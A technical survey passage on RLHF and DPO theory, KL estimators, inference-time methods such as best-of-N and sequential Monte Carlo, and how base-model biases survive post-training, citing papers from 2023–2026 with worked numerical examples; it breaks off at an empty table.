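Computing the KL divergence exactly requires summing over every possible response, so programs estimate it from samples. Let ρ be the probability of a token in the reference model divided by its probability in the model being trained. Two common estimates are K1, which is −log ρ, and K3, which is ρ − 1 − log ρ and is less noisy. Both average to the correct divergence when the samples come from the current version of the model being trained.

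*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that an estimate can be correct on average and still produce an incorrect update. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for a given response and which responses the model writes. Adding the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, accounts for only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward accounts for only the second. For K1, the first effect averages to zero because the probabilities must always sum to one. K1 therefore works when subtracted from the reward, but in the loss it only adds noise, whatever the value of β.

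| Estimate and place | Average effect | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Reversed penalty, KL(π0‖π), for each token | Stable |

Popular implementations of GRPO put K3 in the loss, so they optimize for a different target from the one in the formula. In the example of the question about the blue sky, if each of the three responses is a single token and β is 1, the standard target gives the full explanation 21% of the time, while the optimum under the reversed penalty gives it 44%.

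Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers. With β at 0.05, switching Qwen from K3 in the loss to K1 in the reward produced average relative accuracy gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The experiments measured accuracy, not distance from π*, and did not involve human preferences. In large training runs, the responses often come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, in which case none of the four versions gives the correct penalty.

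### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 to avoid both the reward model and the sampling. The derivation starts from the target formula solved for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log[ π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) ] + β·log Z(x).

Z(x) is impossible to compute in practice, but the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Write y_w for the response that the rater preferred and y_l for the other. Both rewards contain the same β·log Z(x), which cancels, leaving

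P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( β·log[ π*(y_w|x)/π0(y_w|x) ] − β·log[ π*(y_l|x)/π0(y_l|x) ] ).

Only probabilities from two language models remain. DPO replaces π* with the model in training, π, and adjusts its weights to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. The loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ( β·log[ π(y_w|x)/π0(y_w|x) ] − β·log[ π(y_l|x)/π0(y_l|x) ] ).

The quantity β·log(π/π0) acts as an implied reward, so the language model serves as its own reward model.

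Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the implied reward is right for every possible response. Many researchers had concluded that the two are equivalent, but the paper argues that no method of learning from examples can guarantee this condition. The most one can expect is a small average error on the kinds of responses in the data.

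### What the comparisons leave open

We return to the headache question, keeping only answers A (the painkiller) and C (the copper bracelet) and adding E, which recommends an unfamiliar herbal extract. The reference model now gives A, C and E probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Raters compare only A and C, and prefer A 80% of the time. With β = 1, A's reward must exceed C's by log 4, or 1.39, so the odds of A to C in the target are (0.5/0.4) × 4, or 5 to 1, and the DPO loss depends only on the odds between these two answers.

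| Model | A | C | E | DPO loss | KL from π0 | Implied reward of E minus that of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| First solution | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.16 | −0.41 |
| Second solution | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.500 | 1.95 | 4.54 |

Both solutions fit the data perfectly. The second one recommends the herbal extract 94% of the time although no rater ever saw it.

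RLHF has no data on E either, so its reward model has to extrapolate. But for E to reach 94%, the reward model would have to score it 4.54 points above A. Developers commonly clip or normalize rewards, which rules out a gap that large. If E can score at most two points above C, its probability in the RLHF target is at most 24%, because the target also depends on E's low prior probability.

The DPO loss permits the second solution but does not push toward it. If each answer had its own adjustable parameter, gradient descent from the reference model would end near (0.77, 0.15, 0.08), which is harmless. In a real network the answers share parameters, so a change meant for A and C also changes the probability of E, raising or lowering it depending on what the network has learned.

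Song and colleagues formalize this weakness as a theorem. Their counterexample has three responses, the third of which has zero probability in the reference model. If the implied rewards of the first two are both too low by the same small amount e, the comparison between them is still exactly right. But in the simplest case their probabilities add up to only exp(−e/β), and the third response gets the rest. With e = 0.1 and β = 0.1, it gets 63% of the probability. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so the RLHF objective is minus infinity. A response with a prior probability of one in a million, instead of zero, could receive the same 63%.

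The theorem's guarantees depend on coverage. Let C be the largest ratio π(y|x)/π0(y|x) that any model π could produce, where π0 is the reference model. If C is finite, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most proportional to C times the root-mean-square error of the implied reward. If C is infinite, there is no guarantee for DPO. For RLHF, the same bound holds with a smaller constant, the largest ratio among models within 2R′/β nats of the reference model, where R′ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give.

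These constants are enormous in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses, and C must be at least that large if a model can favor any one of them. RLHF's constant is never larger, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that it can grow exponentially with the divergence. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect RLHF to be safer than DPO where data are missing, but it does not show that either comes close to π*.

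Generalization makes the situation better than one would expect from these numbers. In a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, Song and colleagues trained models on comparisons among only the first 50. DPO and RLHF both raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not in the data, because the models had learned from the comparisons which features people liked.

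They also tested a fix called HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty on the model's own responses. In the headache example, a very small penalty would select (0.74, 0.15, 0.12) from the solutions that fit. On a summarization task with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the divergence from the reference model was 27.1 nats with HyPO instead of 44.9, and the average reward was 0.37 instead of 0.16.

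Together these two figures show which model is closer to the target π*. A model's divergence from π* equals log Z − J/β, where J is its score on the RLHF objective. HyPO had a higher reward than DPO and a lower penalty for departing from the prior, so it was at least 17.8 nats closer to the target for that reward model, whatever the value of β. For Pythia-2.8B the same calculation gives about 20 nats.

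### Noisy labels and limited networks

Work from 2025 and 2026 finds that RLHF and DPO can disagree even about responses in the data. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that when a condition implicit in the derivation fails, π* does not minimize the DPO loss, because widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses beyond its value in π* lowers the loss further. In the headache example, this would happen if the data contained only one vote, for A. The recorded preference for A would be 100%, and the loss would keep falling until C's probability reached zero.

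*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) traces another gap to the network having fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Many different reward functions then lead RLHF to the same update, but DPO can express only one of them. If the true reward is one of the others, DPO can only approximate it, and the approximation depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

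The policy DPO learns can depend on which responses raters compare. Suppose a reference model gives three responses equal probability, and the trained model's only parameter, θ, is added to the log-odds of the first over the second and of the second over the third. The first response has a true reward one point higher than the other two, which are tied. With β = 1, DPO sets θ to 1 if raters compare only the first two responses and to 0 if they compare only the last two. RLHF with the correct reward sets θ to about 0.60 in either case.

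### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, and the gap can widen while both fall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. After they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

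The cause is that a network stores a vector for each word, and training on a pair moves the model's internal state along the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose each vector has a single component that measures how negative the word is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −0.5, so training pushes the model toward less negative words. "Never" loses the most probability, as intended, but "No" also loses some and "Yes" gains. This is how the danger of answer E arises in a real network, where the probability goes to a response that was never in the data.

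A falling probability alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. In the blue-sky example, raters would prefer the one-line answer to "No idea", yet the target at β = 0.25 lowers the one-line answer's probability from 25% to 8.4% because the full explanation is better still. Whether a fall is harmful depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when those responses are as good as the preferred one, and suggest that this is often the case in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well.

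Their safety experiment shows the opposite case. They took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, had each write two responses per request, and trained each with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, like the pair "No" and "Never". The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, although refusal was the training's only goal.

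Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar a network's internal representations of two responses are. The score predicted which training pairs caused displacement, while the number of edits separating the two texts did not. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. Developers can therefore avoid the failure by choosing pairs whose two responses are clearly different by this score.

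### DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on larger tasks. They trained Llama-2-7B on comparisons about safety, starting from an SFT model trained on a different dataset. An automatic evaluator judged 41.6% of the SFT model's responses safe, against 55.4% after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. When they first fine-tuned the reference model on safe responses from the comparison dataset, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe or both were safe raised this to 95.8%. DPO thus improved as its data came closer to what the model would write and as the two responses in each pair became more distinct, as we would expect from the results on coverage and displacement.

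The difference was largest on competitive programming. With 1,000 generated programs and ten submissions per problem, the SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO, which was trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset instead of the model's own attempts, solved none and produced many meaningless code fragments.

These results show that PPO can outperform DPO, but not that it comes closer to π*. They measure task success, the best PPO runs used a moving reference model, and on the programming problems PPO received exact test results as its reward. Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that every PPO solution minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are not PPO solutions. Their counterexample resembles the headache example, except that the third response has zero prior probability and the raters never disagree.

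Collecting new comparisons as the model changes addresses the missing data directly. If a model began recommending the herbal extract 94% of the time, the extract would appear in most of the next round's comparisons, and raters could reject it. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) develops this into an iterative form of DPO and reports better results than standard DPO. The method uses the original π0 as the reference throughout, so β means the same thing in every round.

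Xu and colleagues instead reset the reference model after each round. Their iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, at 99.9%, but its responses were much less helpful. It solved only 3.2% of the competitive programming problems, still well below the SFT model.

### When different algorithms agree

In September 2026, Fan compared several methods, not including DPO, on the Qwen3 models, giving each the same budget for generating responses and updating weights. The first test measured whether PPO and GRPO would change Qwen3-4B in the same direction, using the cosine similarity of their updates, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 1.000 in all three runs when responses were drawn from a distribution tied to the reference model. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.36 without that tie, when the samples overlapped less with the target.

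The comparison covers only the last two layers of the network, and PPO and GRPO are closely related methods. Reward-weighted SFT, which imitates sampled responses with weights of exp(r/β), has the same ideal target. Yet even with good overlap, its updates had a similarity of only 0.11 to 0.20 with GRPO's, so methods with the same target evidently don't have to follow the same path.

In a second test, on mathematics problems, 99.2% of the groups of responses contained no difference in reward, so there was nothing to learn from them. Switching off the model's extended reasoning and doubling the length limit to 2,048 tokens reduced this to 60.2% and raised the share of responses with a readable answer from 0.6% to 84.6%. Fan presents the missing learning signal as a failure of overlap between the samples and the target, but a simpler explanation is that the shorter limit had cut off most responses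 before they reached an answer.

In the last comparison, the starting model solved 91 of 256 problems. After training, it solved 97 with GRPO, 100 with SFT and 106 with a reward-weighted form of distillation, but the differences between the methods are not statistically significant. We also can't tell from these counts whether the three trained models spread their probability over the correct answers in the same way, as a shared target would require.

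## What does conditioning at inference time keep from the base model?

RLHF and DPO change a model's weights, and both usually don't fully reach the target π*. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and select or steer outputs as the model produces them. They often apply these inference-time methods to chat models, but the methods also work on a base model without SFT, in which case the prior in the formula is the base model itself.

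### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to condition on an event S, such as "the response contains no curse word", is to draw responses from the reference model until one satisfies S. If p(S) is the probability that a single draw succeeds, the chance of ending up with a particular response y in S, on the first draw or any later one, is

π0(y|x)·[ 1 + (1 − p(S)) + (1 − p(S))² + … ] = π0(y|x)/p(S).

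This is exactly the filtered target, with Z(x) = p(S), so responses that pass the filter keep their original relative proportions. Getting one such response takes 1/p(S) draws on average, which is 1.02 for the curse-word filter and 100,000 for a filter that one in 100,000 responses passes.

Rejection sampling also reaches the exponential target. The developer accepts each draw with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* that this can take up to exp(R/β) draws per step, where R is the range of the rewards. For the headache question at β = 0.1, that bound is 485 million draws. The average is only 1.96, because 51% of the reference model's answers already earn the top reward. But the developer has to know the top reward to get this average. If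 they know only that no answer can score above 2, the average rises to about 43,000.

Madhow and colleagues reduce the number of draws by learning a lower ceiling that depends on the partly finished output. The sampler always accepts outputs that score above this ceiling, but the exact target would give them even more weight, so the sampler loses some accuracy for high-scoring outputs. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the method used about a twelfth as many draws as exact rejection sampling and gave similar results.

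Even exact sampling removes only the flaws that the developer's filter catches. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are flawed, and the filter passes every good response but misses a tenth of the flawed ones. Then 99.1% of responses pass, and about 0.1% of those are flawed. Flaws are now ten times rarer, but those the filter misses remain in the same proportions to one another as in the reference model. Running the same filter again changes nothing, but a second filter with the same miss rate and independent mistakes would reduce the flawed share to about 0.01%.

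Conditioning fails when the reference model almost never satisfies the condition. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) condition on the model's factual claims being trustworthy. Another language model rates its confidence in each claim, and a response passes if the product of the ratings exceeds a threshold, which they set using questions with known errors. For some questions nothing the model writes would pass, so they mix a small fixed probability of declining to answer into the prior. If that probability is 1% and half of the model's answers pass, the sampler declines 2% of the time. If one answer in 10,000 passes, it declines 99% of the time. On biographies and mathematics problems, this method gave more useful answers than deleting doubtful claims afterward, with the same statistical guarantee.

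### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. A response can be returned only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most N·π0(y|x), so no response or group of responses can become more than N times as likely as before. If a group of responses with total prior probability p scores below all others, one of them is returned only when all N draws come from that group, which happens with probability p^N.

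Both facts also follow from an exact formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-N returns a response y with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N, where F is the probability that a random reference response scores no higher than y, and F⁻ is the probability that it scores lower.

The exponential formula never multiplies a response's probability by less than exp(−R/β), but best-of-N has no such floor. If the lowest-scoring 10% of responses are harmful, best-of-16 returns a harmful response with probability 10⁻¹⁶, whereas the exponential target with R/β = 20 does so with probability at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Best-of-N protects well against harmful responses only when they are a minority. If they make up 90% of the prior, best-of-16 still returns one 19% of the time.

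*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the change in probability for responses in the middle of the ranking as a factor of N·u^(N−1), where u is the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. The formula holds when each response is very improbable, as most long texts are. At N = 16, only the top 17% of responses become more likely. The top response becomes 16 times as likely, and the median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

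This factor has a Bayesian interpretation. Since u is the chance that a response beats one random response from the reference model, u^(N−1) is the chance that it beats N − 1 independent ones. Best-of-N therefore samples from the reference model conditional on the response beating N − 1 others. By symmetry, this event has probability 1/N, so conditioning on it can multiply a response's probability by at most N. The exponential formula gives the same distribution when the reward is log u and β is 1/(N − 1). Because log u falls without limit toward the bottom of the ranking, the factor can be arbitrarily close to zero.

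Best-of-N is thus an exact posterior, but its evidence is the response's rank, not the size of its reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates the difference with three responses that have prior probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns the middle response half the time and gets an average reward of 0.24. An exponential target at the same KL divergence from the prior, 0.42 nats, averages 0.32 because it puts more probability on the response with by far the highest reward.

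The remedy in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* is to pick one of the N draws at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As N grows, the output distribution converges to the exponential target, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats with 3 draws at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the same guarantee takes about 55,000 draws.

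For the headache question, the last column shows how the methods treat the overdose (D) if the reward model mistakenly scores it at 3, two points above the good answers. Best-of-N breaks ties at random, which preserves the odds between A and B.

| Method | A | B | C | D | D if its reward is wrongly 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Filter: reward of at least 1 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
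| Best-of-16 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Exponential target, β = 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.999 |

All three methods give nearly the same answers when the rewards are correct. With the mistake in the rewards, the exponential target recommends the overdose almost every time, while best-of-16 can make that recommendation at most 16 times as likely as it was under the base model.

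The average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over the responses that best-of-N returns is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference model, though many papers had treated it as exact. For example, if a model has two equally likely responses and one is better, best-of-N returns the worse one with probability 1/2^N. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is close to exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the N draws.

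### How many draws are too many?

A larger N gives the reference model π0 more chances to produce a good response, but also a bad one that the reward model overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze this trade-off in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* by comparing best-of-N with an ideal model π* that earns a high true reward. They measure coverage by C, the average of π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) over the ideal model's responses. If the ideal model is the reference model filtered to correct answers, and the reference model is right 1% of the time, C is 100.

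Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's own responses. Up to constants and a logarithm, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

R·C/N + √N·ε.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the draws are more likely to include a good response. The second follows from the limit derived above. No response becomes more than N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the selected responses is at most N times larger than before selection. With C = 100, a developer may need several hundred draws to find a good answer, and at N = 400 the typical error on the selected responses can be 20 times ε.

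Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below √C·ε in general. Best-of-N can miss this limit even with the best N, and gets worse without bound as N grows. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from a different reweighting of the same prior, which replaces the exponential with a straight line:

π0(y|x)·max( 0, (r(x,y) − λ)/β ),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ disappear, and the others gain in proportion to how far they exceed it. Sampling takes roughly R/β draws instead of exp(R/β), and extra draws no longer increase the risk from reward errors.

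They tested both methods on grade-school math problems, drawing 8,192 responses per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method raised it by 12.4%. The comparison gives their method an advantage, since they chose the best β for it but did not tune N. Many of the differences are also within the margin of error.

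In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that the earlier analysis, which Block co-authored, used the wrong measure of success. For essays or conversation, people can observe which of two responses is preferred, but not a true numerical reward. Sriraman and Block therefore measure how often a method's response beats one from the reference model, and judge the reward model by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse.

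The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Win rate seems the better measure for ordinary quality, since it matches the data that reward models learn from. But it gives too little weight to rare serious harm, because a dangerous answer counts as a single loss, just as a slightly clumsy one does. The earlier paper's examples of best-of-N performing badly involve large errors on improbable responses, which barely affect win rate.

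Too large an N still does damage under either measure. Sriraman and Block propose keeping the best N/M of the N draws and returning one of them at random. With M = 16 and 1,600 draws, for example, the method picks at random from the top 100. As N grows, this approaches exact conditioning on the response scoring in the top sixteenth of the reference model's responses. No response becomes more than about M times as likely, however large N is. Responses within the top group keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, including any bad responses that the reward model wrongly placed there.

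### Sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling and best-of-N score only complete responses, so they waste most of their computation when good responses are rare. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead checks many partial responses as the model writes them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) apply it to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their target is the reference distribution multiplied by any nonnegative score φ for the whole text, which covers both filters and the exponential formula.

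φ applies to a finished text, but the model has to choose each token before the text is finished. Suppose half of a model's book reviews begin with "I loved" and half with "I expected", and that 90% of the first group and 30% of the second are positive. Then 75% of the positive reviews begin with "I loved" and 25% with "I expected". A sampler reproduces these proportions exactly if it multiplies the probability of each opening by its chance of leading to a positive review, 0.9 or 0.3, and renormalizes. A sampler that always picks "I loved" never produces the 25% of positive reviews that begin with "I expected".

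These chances are lookahead scores, or "twist functions". The ideal score for a partial text is the average of φ over all the ways the reference model might finish it. Computing this average exactly is impossible in practice, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to estimate it. In its simplest form, the algorithm keeps K partial texts and repeats three steps:

1. The reference model adds one token to each text.
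2. The algorithm gives each text a weight, which is its new lookahead score divided by its previous one.
3. The algorithm draws K texts from the current set in proportion to their weights, with replacement, so promising texts multiply and poor ones disappear.

At the last token, the true φ replaces the lookahead score, so the output approaches the exact target as K grows, even if the lookahead scores are poor. But with small K, the copying in the third step can leave all the surviving texts with the same opening. Letting the lookahead scores influence which token comes next makes the method more efficient.

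Longer texts need more accurate scores. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) study responses of T steps, where a step might be a sentence. An ideal score equals the average of the scores one step later, so they measure each score's error by how far it departs from that average. If this error is at most proportional to 1/T, the computation needed for accurate sampling grows only polynomially with T. If the errors are not small, it can grow exponentially. A rough calculation shows why. Compounded over 100 steps, a 1% error becomes a factor of 2.7, while a 10% error becomes a factor of nearly 14,000.

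Many systems save computation by using the scores to guide a single text. Zhu and Lu prove that this cannot reach the target to arbitrary accuracy unless the scores are perfect. A system can solve this problem by adding a step that proposes changes to the text and accepts or rejects them according to the target, but this takes more computation.

### Prompting

Prompting takes far less compute than any of these methods. A developer puts an instruction before the user's question, and the model responds to both. This conditions the distribution on the text beginning with that instruction, which is different from conditioning on the response having the desired property. For instance, replies to a request for swearing differ from ordinary replies that happen to contain a swear word.

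Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *PosteriorBench*. They drew 50 million short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, for each of 20 real user prompts. They used simple text-matching rules to label every response for seven behaviors, such as profanity, Chinese characters or mentions of goblins. From these they built 21 tasks, with the probability of the behavior ranging from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. Because the responses come from the model's own distribution, those that show the behavior are exact samples from the posterior.

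Each method then had to yield a sampler that produces the behavior at least 10% of the time and uses at most twice the original model's compute per response. Xun and colleagues measured the KL divergence in both directions between the sampler's successful responses and the true posterior, to detect both missing kinds of response and unrealistic ones.

Prompting stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences (roughly, responses generated or scored), even when the search covered up to 131,072 candidate prompts. Fine-tuning on exact posterior samples kept improving, but overtook prompting only after about a million inferences. In one task, the user asks what "get sandbagged" means and the reply must contain a particular swear word, which happens in about one in 18,000 responses.

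| Method | Inferences to build | KL(posterior‖sampler), capped | KL(sampler‖posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on exact samples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Best prompt by an automatic score | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Adding a vector to the model's internal activations | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

A divergence of 25 nats means that a typical response from the prompted model is about 70 billion times less likely under the true posterior than under the prompted model itself. The sample replies also differ visibly, since the one from the posterior explains the idiom and swears in passing, while the one from the prompted model insults the user and ignores the question.

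Mixing several prompts covered more of the posterior. Using the prompt for only the first part of a response and letting the original model finish it reduced the divergence in both directions. Neither method came close to exact conditioning. Prompts also remained far from the posterior on two models of about 30 billion parameters, although Xun and colleagues tested only two tasks on each.

The benchmark also included the network that Zhao and colleagues train to produce lookahead scores. The network did no better than fine-tuning on exact samples, but the test was hard for it because it learned only from yes-or-no labels and the limit on compute per response rules out running many texts in parallel.

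Prompting is therefore not exact conditioning. It may not preserve the prior odds between responses that satisfy the condition, and it has no limit like best-of-N's on how much more common an unusual response can become.

Most of the tasks are proxies for unwanted behavior, but the formula for the filtered target is the same whether S means "contains profanity" or "admits uncertainty". When a developer prompts a model for careful answers, the replies may differ from the careful answers it would give without the prompt.

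The size of the gap may not carry over, because chat models are trained to follow some requests and refuse others. For example, when Xun and colleagues directly instructed the small model to encourage suicide, it never reached the 10% threshold. Desired properties are also often common already, so exact conditioning takes little computation. If 90% of a model's responses have the property and a program can check for it, rejection sampling needs about 1.1 draws on average.

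## Which biases and values of the base model survive?

In the formula for π*, outputs with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the base model, whether they differ in wording, politics or prejudice. A real assistant's bias is harder to trace, because it may come from the base model, the reward, or post-training examples unrelated to either.

Suppose someone asks for the greatest thing in the world, and the only possible answers are "freedom" and "love". Let L(π) be the logarithm of the odds that model π says "freedom". Taking logarithms of the odds rule, and adding the steps before and after it, gives

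L(final) = L(base) + [ L(π0) − L(base) ] + ( r(freedom) − r(love) )/β + [ L(final) − L(π*) ].

The first term comes from the base model, the second from SFT and the third from the reward, while the fourth measures how far training missed its target. If the base model is three times as likely to produce "freedom" as "love" and SFT halves those odds, the reference model's odds are 1.5 to 1. A reward gap of 0.1 in favor of "freedom" at β = 0.1 multiplies these odds by 2.7, giving 4.1 to 1. If the finished model then produces "freedom" six times as often as "love", imperfect training accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

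Few experiments measure all four terms, but each source of bias leaves different traces.

| Source of the bias | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Base model | The bias is present before post-training, and two base models stay different after identical post-training |
| Reward | The reward model gives biased text a higher score, and the bias in the trained model grows as β falls |
| Post-training | The base model lacks the bias, it appears at a particular stage, and different base models acquire it from the same data |

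The easiest test is to compare a base model with its aligned version. This test is weak on its own, since a base model may appear unbiased only because it fails to answer the question. Experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed are more informative.

### Exchanging the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran such an exchange for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists study in people. One example is the framing effect, where someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one with a biasing element. For anchoring, the neutral prompt is a question about what share of a budget to allocate, and the biasing prompt adds an earlier question about whether the share should exceed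 74%. The difference between the answers is scored from −1 to 1, and positive values match the human bias.

They chose two base models whose tuned versions had developed opposite biases. OLMo-7B's SFT data was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5-11B's was Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. The certainty effect in the table is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

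| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Itzhak and colleagues then tuned each base model on both datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models resembled those with the same base rather than those tuned on the same dataset, which is evidence against the instruction data being the cause of the biases. On the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive, whichever dataset they were tuned on. Some biases nearly vanished with one seed and were strong with another, but averages over the three seeds still correlated with the scores of the original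 tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

The models group more by base model than by instruction data, but only loosely, and much of the variation follows neither. A silhouette score measures how well items fit their assigned groups, with 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no structure. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by base, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. In the distances Itzhak and colleagues report, two models with the same base were about 11% closer than two with different bases, while two with the same instruction data were about 4% closer than two with different data.

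OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so any of these could explain the grouping by base model. A second comparison reduces this problem by using two more similar models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, in versions that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. These versions also grouped by base model.

Both models in the table scored close to zero on all three biases before tuning, so SFT did not simply preserve an existing bias. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which tuning brings out. The data support only the weaker claim that the base model influences which biases a given course of SFT will produce. The formula for π* cannot express that kind of inheritance, because it only multiplies probabilities that the earlier model already assigns.

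### SFT and political stances

The instruction data have a much larger effect on opinions about public questions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the stances of four base models, two Llama 3 and two Qwen3, through SFT and then preference training. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

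SFT moved the stances early and toward those in its examples. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly peaking within the first 9% of training. When the same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the probability of a neutral answer changed by only 0.01, and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach political views, but 72.3% of the relevant examples that Bhatia and colleagues sampled from WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive.

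A model trained on WildChat picks up some of the caution of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI built from a different base model. When RLHF or DPO then uses that model as its reference, the prior includes habits from another company's chatbot.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and requires only that the preferred response be more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. They conclude that preference training on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed stances little or not at all, though their own figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform than that.

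| Change in probability of a supportive answer | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
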